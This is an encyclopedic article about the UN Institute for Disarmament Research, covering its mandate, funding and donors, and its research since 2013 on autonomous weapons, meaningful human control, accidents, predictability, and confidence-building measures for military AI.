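# The UN Institute for Disarmament Research and its work on military AI and autonomous weapons

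## The institute, its mandate and who pays for it

The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) is a research institute in Geneva that studies weapons, arms control and international security. It belongs to the UN but runs its own research, and governments pay for most of it through voluntary contributions. It has studied weapons that choose their own targets since 2013, and it now works on all military uses of artificial intelligence (AI). Its other work includes small arms in West Africa and the verification of nuclear disarmament. In 2025 it had 77 posts and spent $13.6 million, according to the *Report of the Director of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research* (2026).

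France proposed the institute in 1978, at the UN General Assembly's first special session on disarmament. It opened in 1980 inside the UN's training institute, and the Assembly made it autonomous in 1982, according to a short history by the United Nations. The institute was short of money from the start. It had a deficit of $159,700 in September 1984, according to a budget paper from the United Nations (1984). Its proposed budget for 1985 was $439,200, two thirds of which depended on pledges from three governments.

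UNIDIR still works under the statute that the UN General Assembly approved in December 1984. Its mandate is to supply states with data on security and disarmament, help all of them take an informed part in disarmament efforts, assist negotiations with "objective and factual studies", and do longer-term research that might prompt new talks. It can publish, convene meetings, train diplomats and brief governments, but it has no mandate to negotiate, inspect or verify, and states are not obliged to follow its advice.

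A Board of Trustees adopts the work programme and budget. The UN Secretary-General appoints the Director after consulting the Board, and the Director reports to the General Assembly every year. According to a UNIDIR backgrounder, the Assembly's First Committee, where all member states deal with disarmament and international security, formally considers the institute every five years. The Assembly can also assign it work, so political pressure can come from member states in the Assembly as well as from donors. On 17 December 1984, the day it approved the statute, the Assembly asked UNIDIR for a report on Israel's nuclear armament.

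### The weapons and the talks

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. This is a working description because states have not agreed on a definition. Diplomats at the UN use the term "lethal autonomous weapon systems", or LAWS.

States discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty on weapons that may cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. The discussions take place in a Group of Governmental Experts, whose mandate the treaty's parties extended in 2023, according to the United Nations. Despite the group's name, its members are state representatives. They work by consensus, so one government can hold up a text that all the others accept.

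The UN's phrase "AI in the military domain" covers much more than autonomous weapons. *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain and its Implications for International Peace* (Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues, 2025) includes command and control, intelligence, logistics, training and back-office support, as well as autonomy in drones. It also notes that states disagree about where the military domain ends, since some armed forces police borders, fight organised crime or deliver disaster relief, while others operate only on the battlefield. The General Assembly adopted its first resolution on military AI in December 2024. An expert group in Geneva deals with autonomous weapons, while resolutions on military AI as a whole go through the First Committee in New York. UNIDIR advises in both places but has no vote.

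Military AI and autonomy came onto UNIDIR's agenda gradually. The research on autonomy began under Theresa Hitchens, an American who was Director from 2009 to 2014. In 2015, under her Finnish successor, Jarmo Sareva, UNIDIR told the General Assembly that it offered "fresh ideas on emerging issues" while the disarmament machinery struggled to deliver results. Renata Dwan of Ireland took over in 2018. That year the Board endorsed a research agenda with five headings, including one on new weapon technologies that covered cyberattacks and increasing autonomy.

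Robin Geiss, a German professor of international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict), has led the institute since April 2021. Security and technology was one of five programmes in its research agenda for 2022–2025, and the governance of emerging technologies is one of its three priorities for 2026–2030. On the web page for UNIDIR's Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security, which opened in 2026, Geiss says "no global security issue is more urgent than AI".

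### The Security and Technology Programme

The programme responsible for AI is the institute's largest, with 20.5 of the 77 posts in 2025. UNIDIR's *Security and Technology* page lists its remit as cyber security, AI, lethal autonomous weapon systems and uncrewed systems, with quantum computing a recent addition. The programme also maintains two online portals that map states' policies on AI and on cyber security. UNIDIR's *Countering the proliferation of artificial intelligence* (2025) announced a project on how malicious actors could acquire AI capabilities and whether existing non-proliferation and arms control arrangements could help to stop them.

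Giacomo Persi Paoli headed the programme through most of the work on military AI. He came from the research organisation RAND Europe and had previously spent 14 years as a warfare officer in the Italian Navy, according to UNIDIR's *Giacomo Persi Paoli* profile. Yasmin Afina and Ioana Puscas, both now senior researchers, appear repeatedly in the institute's AI publications and contributed to the 2025 report on military AI. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Conference (2023) described Afina's field as the intersection of international security, international law and AI.

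The programme's leadership changed in 2026. In June, UNIDIR still introduced Persi Paoli as head of the programme in an interview about the new centre. By the autumn it was advertising the post at a higher grade than in its 2025 staffing table, with a deadline of 20 September. In November its staff pages listed Persi Paoli as a fellow and Francesca Bosco as acting head. Bosco previously worked at the World Economic Forum, at the UN's crime and justice research institute and, most recently, as chief strategy officer of Protect.NGO, according to her UNIDIR profile. By late November the head's post was no longer listed on UNIDIR's *Join our team* page, but UNIDIR's pages listed no permanent successor. Two AI research posts were still open, with a deadline of 6 December.

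Whoever gets the job will have to raise money as well as direct research, because the advertisement requires experience of "mobilizing and managing resources". Sixteen of the programme's 20.5 posts are held under individual contractor agreements, not UN staff contracts. UNIDIR likes contractor agreements because they cost less and it can scale them to its needs. But the salaries are in dollars and aren't adjusted for exchange rates, so researchers living in Geneva have lost purchasing power as the dollar has weakened. UNIDIR says this makes it harder to keep its best people.

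### Income and earmarks

UNIDIR's revenue fell from $14.3 million in 2024 to $12.7 million in 2025. Spending rose slightly to $13.6 million, and the institute covered the difference with money carried over from earlier years. It had 44 donors, the second-highest number in its history after the record that UNIDIR (2025) reported for 2024. The institute responded to the drop in revenue by freezing new positions and limiting travel to essential trips.

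The UN's regular budget contributes a subvention of about $786,000, or about 6% of the institute's revenue. Nearly all of it pays for the Director and the Executive Officer. The rest covers quarterly briefings for the UN's regional groups and three events a year in countries outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. The statute caps the subvention at half of the institute's assured voluntary income, which would be roughly $5.5 million on the 2025 figures, but member states have kept it far below that.

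UNIDIR's UN subvention may fall to about $629,000 under a 20% cut across much of the UN, and the institute is arguing for an exemption. In December 2024, before the UN's funding crisis of early 2025, an official assessment found that the subvention should cover five more posts, three of them heads of programmes.

For 2027, UNIDIR projects revenue of $10.2 million and expenses of $14.4 million. The $4.2 million deficit would reduce its balance from $10.6 million to $6.4 million, and a second such year would leave about $2 million. The projection uses a deliberately conservative scenario, and donors can still change the outcome. They gave $8.7 million in the first quarter of 2026 alone. For 2026, UNIDIR has an aspirational budget of $16.9 million, which its *Funding and support* page gives as the need for that year, and a conservative budget of $12.6 million.

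Most of the money donors give UNIDIR is earmarked, meaning that it can be spent only on a named project or programme. In 2025, 44% of donor revenue was tightly earmarked, 49% was softly earmarked (tied to a programme), and 7% was not earmarked. The restrictions had eased slightly since 2024, when the shares were 59%, 36% and 5%. The European Union, for example, supports the Science and Technology Watchtower, a three-year project to monitor scientific developments that matter for disarmament (UNIDIR, 2026). The money pays for useful work, but UNIDIR cannot move it to another subject that becomes urgent during the project.

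In its resolution *Activities and operations of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research* (2024), the UN General Assembly repeats its concern that the institute relies almost entirely on voluntary funding. It asks donors to drop or soften their earmarks to protect the institute's "viability, independence, impartiality", but member states continue to earmark their contributions.

### Donors and independence

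The five permanent members of the Security Council have very little financial influence over UNIDIR, even though it writes about their weapons. Together they gave about $859,000 in 2025, under 8% of voluntary contributions. China gave $20,000, and UNIDIR refunded $299,830 to the United States, twice what it received from the country that year. UNIDIR emphasizes that all five have contributed for four years running, which has political value, but the sums are largely symbolic.

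The European Union and Germany gave about $2 million each, together 36% of the total. Losing either one would reduce the institute's income more than losing all five permanent members of the Security Council. The table compares selected donors from the Director's report with the programme funders listed in Persi Paoli and colleagues' 2025 report on military AI.

| Donor | Given to UNIDIR in 2025 | Share of voluntary contributions | Named as a funder of the programme |
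|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | $2,026,287 | 18.3% | No |
| Germany | $1,966,585 | 17.8% | Yes |
| Switzerland | $952,639 | 8.6% | Yes |
| Norway | $930,462 | 8.4% | Yes |
| Italy | $920,408 | 8.3% | Yes |
| Netherlands | $575,000 | 5.2% | Yes |
| Republic of Korea | $453,400 | 4.1% | Yes |
| United Kingdom | $388,085 | 3.5% | No |
| Microsoft | $250,000 | 2.3% | Yes |
| France | $201,266 | 1.8% | No |
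| United States | $149,589 | 1.4% | No |
| Russian Federation | $100,000 | 0.9% | No |
| China | $20,000 | 0.2% | No |
| Czechia | $6,996 | 0.1% | Yes |

The amounts are for the whole institute, so they do not show how much each funder paid towards AI work. The list of funders includes no permanent member of the Security Council and no developing country. Every state on it except neutral Switzerland is a military ally of the United States. Microsoft is the only company on the list, and is also UNIDIR's partner in RAISE, the institute's roundtable on AI, security and ethics. Microsoft provides a small share of the institute's income, but it is paying for research on how governments should regulate a technology it sells.

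UNIDIR's statute is its main protection against pressure from donors. The Director and staff may not take instructions from any government or outside authority, and UN auditors check the accounts. The Director may accept money that carries no conditions or that a donor designates for an activity the Board has approved, but needs the Board's consent to accept any other money. UNIDIR also publishes what each donor gives.

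Board members serve in a personal capacity, as SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, noted when its director was joining. In practice, they are less separate from governments than this suggests. The chair is a serving Jamaican ambassador, and the other members UNIDIR lists include a Chinese diplomat and at least one national of each permanent member of the Security Council.

These rules make it hard for a donor to dictate a finding, but they do much less to stop donors from deciding which questions UNIDIR studies, because a gift for an activity already in the work programme needs no separate vote. On military AI, donors' policy and UNIDIR's work overlap closely. The Netherlands, the Republic of Korea and Spain have each hosted one of the REAIM summits on responsible military AI, which states hold outside the UN. All three gave UNIDIR between $450,000 and $600,000 in 2025. Before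 the third summit, they conducted five regional consultations. UNIDIR's *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (2026) is about these consultations, and UNIDIR's Director counts such consultations among the institute's own achievements for the year.

Persi Paoli and colleagues, whose programme receives Dutch and Korean money, credit the summits those countries hosted with widening the debate beyond autonomous weapons, which is probably fair. However, their main recommendation is a regular process under the UN, a rival to the summits, so it is hard to read as a favour to the hosts. They do put voluntary norms ahead of binding rules, which would suit Microsoft and most governments with advanced armed forces. But this may also be as much as divided states would accept, so it is weak evidence of funders' influence.

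UNIDIR can also face pressure from inside the UN. The Secretary-General's UN80 reform aims to make the organisation leaner, and UNIDIR is an obvious candidate for closer integration because it is small and works alongside the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs. UNIDIR has told the General Assembly that it is ready for more "strategic alignment" with that office, provided it keeps the autonomy its statute grants.

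## From 2013 to 2021: Research on autonomous weapons

UNIDIR began studying autonomous weapons in 2013, the year diplomats took up the subject. That spring Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, called for a moratorium on "lethal autonomous robots" because they might threaten the rights to life and dignity. In November the CCW's members agreed to discuss autonomous weapons, and they held informal expert meetings in each of the next three years. Many governments felt they knew too little about the technology to take part.

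Kerstin Vignard led UNIDIR's work on autonomy in this period, and much of it was for those governments. The main product was a series of short "observation papers" called *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*. For at least two of them, UNIDIR first brought together about 15 lawyers, engineers, philosophers and military specialists. It also held public events, including a panel on the risks of autonomous weapons on 11 April 2016.

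The series began in May 2014 with *Framing Discussions on the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*. UNIDIR chose the word "technologies" to cover robots and whole weapon systems as well as single weapons. A 2015 paper on ethics discussed whether a lawful weapon is also morally acceptable, and acknowledged that there could be a moral duty to use one that reduces overall harm. Another paper covered autonomy at sea. UNIDIR's later research drew most on the arguments in the papers on human control, definitions and accidents.

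### Meaningful human control

Article 36, a British campaign group, coined the phrase "meaningful human control" and wanted people to have such control over each attack. The phrase caught on at the first CCW expert meeting in May 2014, but people often repeated it without mentioning individual attacks.

UNIDIR's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), which drew on an expert meeting and interviews, examines the confusion over what "meaningful human control" meant. Control could apply to the weapon as a whole, to its critical functions (finding, tracking, selecting and attacking targets) or to each attack. Some people thought an operator had to make every decision to attack, while others thought good design and reliable performance provided enough control. A weapon that picks its own targets fails the first standard but could pass the second, so two governments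 could endorse the phrase and still disagree about the same weapon.

UNIDIR nevertheless found the concept useful. Governments could discuss it without technical knowledge, and it fitted the law of armed conflict, which assumes human judgement. The paper lists eight factors that affect control:

- how well people know the weapon
- where it may operate
- for how long
- how predictable it is
- whether it targets people or equipment
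- whether it moves
- how strictly it must comply with the law
- whether anyone can verify the rules

Time limits on autonomous weapons have a precedent in the 1907 Hague Convention, which restricts how long unanchored sea mines can stay active. But a navy could reactivate a weapon at the end of each period, and outsiders could not easily check that a vessel out of contact had switched itself off.

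A standard strict enough to stop new weapons could also outlaw existing ones, which gives armed forces a reason to keep the standard vague. Israel's Iron Dome and the American Aegis system defend against incoming attacks with a high degree of autonomy, and few people object. The Harpy, a munition that loiters over a wide area, attacks without a human approving the specific target. Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, noted that many uncontroversial weapons would fail one minimum standard proposed at the 2014 meeting.

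UNIDIR also considered two alternatives to human control. The first was to ask only whether a machine would predictably obey the law of armed conflict. In theory, engineers could test this before deployment, but they would have to turn legal judgements into data, and an algorithm might, for example, count every male aged 15 to 45 as a combatant. The second was to require human intent behind every killing, but it was unclear whether this meant the intent of the programmer, the commander or the operator. UNIDIR thought that human control covered both ideas. It also suggested that the term might not need a precise definition, since treaties use "unnecessary suffering" without defining it.

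In *UNIDIR White Paper on Meaningful Human Control* (2014), the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, called UNIDIR's paper an important contribution. By October 2017, 19 states supported a ban on autonomous weapons and many more endorsed meaningful human control, but they still had no shared definition of either term.

### The definition problem

In 2016 the CCW's members set up the Group of Governmental Experts and told it to work on a definition of autonomous weapons. UNIDIR wrote a primer for the group, *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2017), based mainly on official statements and the technical and legal literature. It describes three ways to define such weapons.

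A technical definition lists what the machine can do. The CCW usually defines weapons this way, but engineers can add autonomy to almost any weapon, and new technology soon makes such a list out of date. The same hardware can also be used for defence or attack. A human-centred definition is based on the role that people keep, which makes it easier to discuss but harder to test. A definition by task depends on what people have delegated to the machine, usually selecting and attacking targets, and may cover weapons that armies already use.

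UNIDIR recommended that states first agree what role people must keep, then identify the tasks where autonomy threatens that role, and only then discuss technical features. The primer also urged states to define the whole category of autonomous weapons before deciding which ones to regulate, because otherwise a state could protect its own weapons by leaving them out of the definition.

The six sample definitions in the primer show how far apart states and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) were.

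| Proposed by | What makes a weapon autonomous | A difficulty UNIDIR raised |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | It selects and engages targets that match set criteria, and people cannot stop the attack after launch | Excludes weapons that people can recall |
| France | It has no human supervision and no link to the chain of command | Excludes weapons that occasionally contact a commander |
| ICRC | It selects and attacks targets without human intervention | "Select" can mean several things |
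| Switzerland | It partly or fully replaces a person in tasks governed by the law of armed conflict | Could cover almost all present-day weapons |
| United Kingdom | It understands higher-level intent and can choose a course of action | Nobody knows how to test for understanding |
| United States | Once activated, it selects and engages targets without further human intervention | Unclear when "selection" takes place |

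Under the French and Dutch definitions, very few systems would count as autonomous weapons, and responsible armed forces would have little reason to want most of them. A ban based on these definitions would be easy to accept and would change little.

In 2017 UNIDIR expected that reliably recognizing human intent would remain an unsolved problem for some time. AI models can now follow loosely worded instructions and plan long tasks, so a system that meets the British definition no longer seems far off. UNIDIR's other objection still holds, because a model that usually responds correctly to orders may misinterpret an unusual one, and testers cannot try every order.

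### Accidents and the limits of legal review

Diplomats mostly asked who would be responsible for an unlawful attack, but John Borrie, a UNIDIR researcher, was more interested in attacks that nobody intended. In *Unintentional risks* (2016), a presentation to the April panel, he asked whether anyone had mapped these dangers systematically. UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016) developed the argument, drawing on an expert meeting and research on accidents in other industries.

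It relies heavily on *Normal Accidents* (1984), by the sociologist Charles Perrow. In a complex system, many parts share connections, so operators cannot easily tell which one has failed. In a tightly coupled system, a fault in one part immediately affects the next. When a system has both properties, a small failure can spread before anyone understands it. During the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979, operators disbelieved some instrument readings that did not fit their idea of how the plant worked.

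Autonomous weapons would probably have both properties. Machine learning makes them hard to inspect, and an enemy will try to jam or deceive them. A commander may order radio silence to preserve surprise, which stops operators from noticing a fault and shutting the weapon down. If both sides use autonomous weapons, the machines could react to each other faster than people can intervene, as trading algorithms have already done in financial "flash crashes".

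The usual remedies can make matters worse. Backup systems add parts that can interact in unexpected ways and may encourage operators to take more risks. Human supervisors tend to trust automated advice too much, and they lose track of events when the machine does most of the work. UNIDIR worried that operators would become scapegoats for machines they could neither understand nor control.

High reliability theorists are more optimistic. They credit training and organisation for the fact that aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres have few accidents for such hazardous operations. UNIDIR doubted that this approach would work for weapons designed to operate mostly without people. That is plausible, but UNIDIR argued entirely by analogy and gave no accident rate. Its argument is good evidence that autonomous weapons will have accidents, but much weaker evidence that they will have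 more than the soldiers and weapons they replace.

Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to check whether a new weapon would break international law, but this review does not solve the problem either. Reviewers depend on tests, which cover only some of the conditions a weapon will meet, and in 2016 engineers could not formally prove how a machine learning system would behave. Google's driverless cars had by then covered more than two million kilometres on real roads, and the company still wanted considerably more testing. Equivalent testing for a battlefield is hard to imagine. A weapon that keeps learning also changes after the review, and some accidents will happen outside the armed conflicts to which the law of war applies.

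UNIDIR suggested three options: a ban or moratorium until developers could demonstrate safety, common technical standards, or at least a discussion of accidents in the CCW. It considered a ban unlikely.

### The black box

Before he came to UNIDIR, Arthur Holland Michel had founded a centre for the study of drones at Bard College in the United States and written a book on aerial surveillance. His study *The Black Box, Unlocked* came out on 22 September 2020, while the Group of Governmental Experts was meeting. The next day he discussed it with Pascale Fung, an AI researcher from Hong Kong, at an online event that UNIDIR announced in *Side event to the 2020 GGE on LAWS* (2020). According to UNIDIR's *Mystery Machines* (2020), the aim was to connect science with policy, because it was still unclear what "predictable" and "understandable" meant for an intelligent system.

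The observation papers had already shown that "predictable" has several meanings. It can mean that a system performs as consistently as it did in tests, which is closer to reliability. It can also mean that people can foresee the system's individual actions, or that they can foresee the consequences, which also depend on the surroundings. For example, a soldier knows exactly what a landmine will do when someone steps on it, but not who that will be.

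Understandability is about why a system acts as it does. A system can be predictable without being understandable, and vice versa. Engineers may predict an image classifier's results well in familiar conditions without knowing which features of the image it uses. They may also understand every rule a drone swarm follows but fail to foresee how hundreds of drones will interact. Neither good test results nor an explanation of a weapon's design is therefore enough to show both that people understand the weapon and that they can predict what it will do in the field.

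*UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021) summarises the study as finding that a system's predictability and understandability depend on the surroundings and the people involved as well as on the machine. An engineer may understand a system that its operator does not, and an operator may be able to predict its behaviour in a desert but not in a city.

This is demanding at every stage. Before deployment, reviewers would have to model how a weapon could fail and what harm each failure would do. Operators would need enough training to judge when the weapon is in a situation it can't handle. After an attack, investigators would have to work out why the system behaved as it did, and whether its users had reasonably anticipated the effects. Spazian and her co-authors say that nobody yet had adequate metrics for either quality, and that existing test methods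 needed a significant overhaul.

More recent AI has strengthened the case for distinguishing between the two ideas. Language models can produce fluent explanations of their own output, but these may not match the process that produced it, so an operator could feel better informed without understanding more.

### Known unknowns

Holland Michel's next report, *Known Unknowns* (May 2021), looked at one source of unpredictability, the data that a weapon gathers about its surroundings. According to UNIDIR (2021), these data must be complete, relevant, accurate and consistent with the data used in development. War makes this difficult. The four most common problems are incomplete data, low-quality data, false data, and differences between the data used in development and the data met in deployment.

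Several kinds of data problems can lead to an unintended attack by an autonomous weapon. Smoke may hide the red cross on an ambulance, leaving the data incomplete. A distant or blurred image may make a tractor look like a military vehicle. An enemy can plant false signals to draw fire onto a building. A system developed with images from one region may misclassify civilian vehicles in another, even when its sensors work perfectly.

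UNIDIR's 2016 safety paper includes a possibly apocryphal story that shows how the last problem can escape notice. Developers train a neural network to recognise tanks, but the tanks in their photographs happen to appear in one kind of weather, so the network learns to distinguish cloudy days from sunny ones. It passes its tests because the test photographs have the same flaw. If a weapon used this network, reviewers would see good results and approve the weapon. A commander would then send it out in different weather, and it could attack vehicles that are not tanks, even though everyone had followed the procedure and nobody had a specific reason to expect the error.

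In *Known Unknowns*, Holland Michel (2021) calls such failures both inevitable and impossible to anticipate. It may be unfair to hold a commander legally responsible for a fault that nobody could have identified. But the commander also knows that all autonomous systems fail sometimes, and could be expected to plan for that.

Armed forces already accept some known failures, such as bombs that don't explode, but they can estimate the share of duds from tests. The error rate of an autonomous weapon is harder to estimate because it may change with the weather, the terrain or the enemy's tactics. The newest systems recognise a far wider range of objects and situations, which should reduce some errors, but enemies can still deceive them. UNIDIR also still listed data quality and bias as technical risks in its 2025 submission to the UN on military AI.

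### People in the chain

*The Human Element in Decisions About the Use of Force* (2020), a UNIDIR paper by Merel Ekelhof and Giacomo Persi Paoli, describes the use of force as the result of decisions by political leaders, developers, commanders, advisers and operators, not just the person who pulls the trigger. They make many of these decisions long before an attack. Leaders set the aims, planners choose the targets and weapons, and a commander may limit the area and time of an operation. Several people have time to check the target of a planned strike, but they have much less time when a target appears suddenly.

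UNIDIR then tried out these ideas in table-top exercises, where 198 experts from 75 countries discussed the effects of adding autonomy to different steps of the targeting process (UNIDIR, 2021). They concluded that a weapon performing every step autonomously was probably not feasible, militarily desirable or legal, but that limited autonomy in certain tasks could be lawful. The exercises gathered a wide range of expert opinion but did not measure how weapons or operators perform. The judgement about feasibility is now the most dated, since AI agents can complete long tasks with little supervision. The military and legal doubts depend less on technical limits.

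The idea of a chain of decisions is more realistic than that of a single trigger pull, but states can also use it to defend greater autonomy. The Netherlands argued in 2017 that people would keep control in the "wider loop" of planning and targeting, even if they could not stop a weapon after launch. UNIDIR replied in its primer that nothing in the technology guarantees that people will keep making those wider decisions. With so many people involved, each may also assume that someone else has checked the target. UNIDIR followed up in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) with interviews with eight experts about the displays and controls operators use to supervise a weapon.

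Bias can enter at any point in this chain. The algorithm that treats all males of a certain age as combatants is gender-biased as well as legally problematic. UNIDIR published a paper on algorithmic bias in 2018, followed in 2021 by Katherine Chandler's *Does Military AI Have Gender?*, which examines how gender biases affect military AI and how to approach it more ethically.

A person decides when an armed drone fires, but this does not guarantee accountability, because the public may never learn who authorised the strike or whom it killed. UNIDIR addressed this problem in a 2017 study on transparency, oversight and accountability for armed drones.

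### The research and the talks

By 2021 UNIDIR had produced 15 in-depth studies on autonomy in weapons. Spazian and colleagues matched the studies' findings to the topics under discussion in the Group of Governmental Experts, from definitions to legal reviews, so that delegates could look up what UNIDIR had found on each one. UNIDIR also published a comparison of states' proposals and updated it in 2023, according to its publication list (2023).

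It is difficult to say how much the research influenced the negotiations. In 2019 the group adopted guiding principles, including one that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons because accountability cannot pass to machines. UNIDIR's papers contain similar ideas, but so do statements by governments, the ICRC and campaigners.

The ICRC has a special role in protecting the law of armed conflict, and in May 2021 it called for new binding rules on autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots is a coalition that campaigns for a treaty. UNIDIR has discussed a ban as one option, but it has to remain useful to states on both sides of the argument.

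SIPRI's work is the most similar to UNIDIR's. Its researchers also study definitions and regulation, and UNIDIR's 2017 primer cites a SIPRI report that classifies definitions in a similar way. *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, has a SIPRI lead author and treats regulation as a matter of managing risk. The main difference is that UNIDIR has a UN mandate to assist negotiations, while SIPRI works outside the UN.

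The talks moved slowly and failed to produce a ban in 2021, which frustrated an opinion writer in Common Dreams (2021). In June 2026 UNIDIR gave delegates a set of scenarios for autonomous weapons in the air, on land and at sea, which were more concrete than its earlier papers. UNIDIR's *Artificial intelligence and autonomy* (2026) page presents them as a common reference for comparing how states interpret the law.

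On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons ("U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty", The Science Diplomat, November 2026). Experts have two years to draft a text, but governments left open whether it will be legally binding. According to the article, the United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

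## From 2022: Advice to states on all military uses of AI

The Geneva talks cover only weapons, but armed forces use AI for many other jobs. UNIDIR had studied AI in military decision-making in *Modernizing Arms Control* (2020), and from 2022 it gave the wider subject much more attention. In 2023 it published Sarah Grand-Clément's *Artificial Intelligence Beyond Weapons*, which covers 18 military tasks other than using force or selecting and engaging targets. Armed forces are trying out or using AI to analyse satellite images, plan missions, route supply convoys and predict when equipment will fail, according to Persi Paoli and colleagues.

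Some of these systems can affect who gets killed. Suppose a program analyses drone footage and flags a group of armed men as a threat. An analyst passes on the warning, and a commander orders a strike. People made the decisions, so rules on autonomous weapons would not apply. But the warning may be wrong if the men live somewhere it is normal to carry a gun and the program's training data did not reflect this.

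UNIDIR also sees benefits. The law of armed conflict forbids attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm compared with the expected military advantage. Persi Paoli and colleagues suggest that AI could combine data on blast radius, population density and timing to advise commanders on whether a strike would be lawful. This could save lives if the data are good, but outdated data would give commanders a wrong answer that looks precise, which they may trust more than a colleague's rough guess.

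### Confidence-building measures

A confidence-building measure is a voluntary step, such as warning a rival about a military exercise, that lowers the risk of mistrust and miscalculation between states. In 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline between their leaders, which they used during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. Thirty-five states meeting in Helsinki in 1975 agreed to share information about major military activities.

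In *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a framing paper for the project, Ioana Puscas studied whether similar steps could work for AI. Puscas pointed out that the same kind of failure can have very different consequences. A mistake in mission planning may affect only one operation, but a drone that strays into a neighbour's airspace during a crisis could start a fight.

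Puscas (2023), in *AI and International Security*, then sorted the risks into two groups. The first covers problems with the technology itself: unsafe behaviour, cyberattacks, and difficulties in how people and machines work together. The second covers dangers to international security: miscalculation, escalation, and the spread of AI capabilities to more states or armed groups.

*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence: A Multilateral Perspective* (Puscas, 2024) concluded the project with a list of ten possible measures. Puscas does not assign each measure to a risk, but most of the connections are clear. Common safety standards and shared testing methods would reduce technical failures. Regular talks between armed forces could prevent miscalculation and escalation, and stronger national controls could slow proliferation. None of the ten is mainly about how people use and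 trust AI systems, though Puscas had identified this as a risk.

In late May 2024 UNIDIR held a workshop with selected states from all the UN's regional groups. Participants scored the measures from 1 (none) to 4 (high) for political acceptability and likely impact. These are the average scores for some of the measures.

| Measure | Acceptability | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Publicly commit to writing a national AI strategy | 3.7 | 3.3 |
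| Share best practices for testing AI | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Raise awareness of AI risks in other disarmament bodies | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Hold regular military talks on scenarios that could escalate | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Agree principles or limits for high-risk uses | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Publish general information on legal reviews of weapons | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Adopt a code of conduct for autonomous weapons | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Create a new international mechanism on AI safety | 2.8 | 3.1 |
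| Create a UN expert group on confidence-building measures for AI | 2.5 | 2.7 |

States were most willing to commit to a national strategy, probably because it carries little political risk. They expected agreed limits on high-risk uses to have the most impact but were less willing to accept them. Military talks scored well on both willingness and expected impact. The new expert group came last, perhaps because small delegations already have too many meetings. Puscas calls the results illustrative, and differences of 0.1 or 0.2 mean little in a survey of one workshop.

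States also disagree about what confidence-building measures are for. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, insists that these measures must not replace a treaty on autonomous weapons. Türkiye wants to give them priority, and the United Kingdom has argued that a treaty could not serve the same purpose. A paper announced by HCSS (2025), a research centre in The Hague, presents the measures as a way to move deadlocked talks forward.

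### Why software is hard to count

The best-known Cold War measures covered things people could see and count. Europe's Vienna Document, for example, limits how often states can hold exercises with more than 40,000 troops or 900 battle tanks.

There is no obvious equivalent for AI. Satellites can photograph a missile silo but not a targeting program. Software is easy to copy, so counting copies reveals little, and an update can change what a program does overnight. Many programs also have both civilian and military uses. An inspector would need access to secret code and data, and would then have to work out how the system would behave in untested conditions.

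States would therefore have to rely largely on what other states tell them. Puscas notes that this is already the case in cyber security, where outsiders can't easily monitor a country's capabilities. The Biological Weapons Convention also has a system of voluntary declarations, but states have submitted few forms and filled them in inconsistently. Some states lack trained staff, though unwillingness is the bigger problem. If a state's ministries don't coordinate, it may also submit false information by accident and create the suspicion that the declarations were supposed to remove.

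Technical progress can also make the forms obsolete. By November 2026 UNIDIR was writing about AI agents. Its *Agentic AI and International Security* (2026) examines their capabilities, the risks they pose to peace and possible safeguards. A declaration that lists a state's AI models would reveal little about its agents if it left out which tools they can use and what they may do without human approval.

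### Nuclear, biological and chemical weapons

The debate about AI and nuclear weapons is mostly about command, control and communications, the systems that warn leaders of an attack and carry their orders. Several nuclear-armed states have declared that they have no plans to integrate AI into nuclear decision-making, according to Persi Paoli and colleagues, and pressure is growing on nuclear powers to exclude or limit AI in these systems. The declarations are welcome, but a president could make the final decision personally and still rely on AI for the warning that an attack is under way.

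Secrecy makes it hard to go into more detail, and UNIDIR acknowledges that any detailed discussion of AI in these systems is partly speculative. AI could also bring benefits by helping inspectors monitor nuclear sites and verify disarmament.

For biological and chemical weapons, the main concern is AI's role in research and development. AI speeds up useful work such as drug discovery, but it could also reduce the expertise people need to cause harm. The United Nations' *Current developments in science and technology and their potential impact* (2025) reports that AI companies and some national AI safety institutes have begun assessing these risks. AI could also help spread false claims about biological or chemical weapons.

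These dangers need different safeguards. A few governments control all the nuclear weapons, so their promises could significantly reduce the nuclear danger. But many companies, universities and laboratories do biological and chemical research, and governments' promises about their own armed forces would not cover them.

### National strategies and other tools

UNIDIR's most practical work for governments is on national strategies, the measure that respondents to the survey found most acceptable. Yasmin Afina wrote UNIDIR's *Draft Guidelines for the Development of a National Strategy on AI* (2024) after focus groups with states that March. Most national AI strategies at the time barely mentioned security and defence, although the UN Secretary-General and the first REAIM summit had both called in 2023 for strategies on responsible AI.

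The draft contains 103 guidelines. Of these, 37 are about the process, such as whom to consult and how to review the strategy later. The other 66 cover substance, including data, buying technology from abroad, legal compliance and what to do in an emergency.

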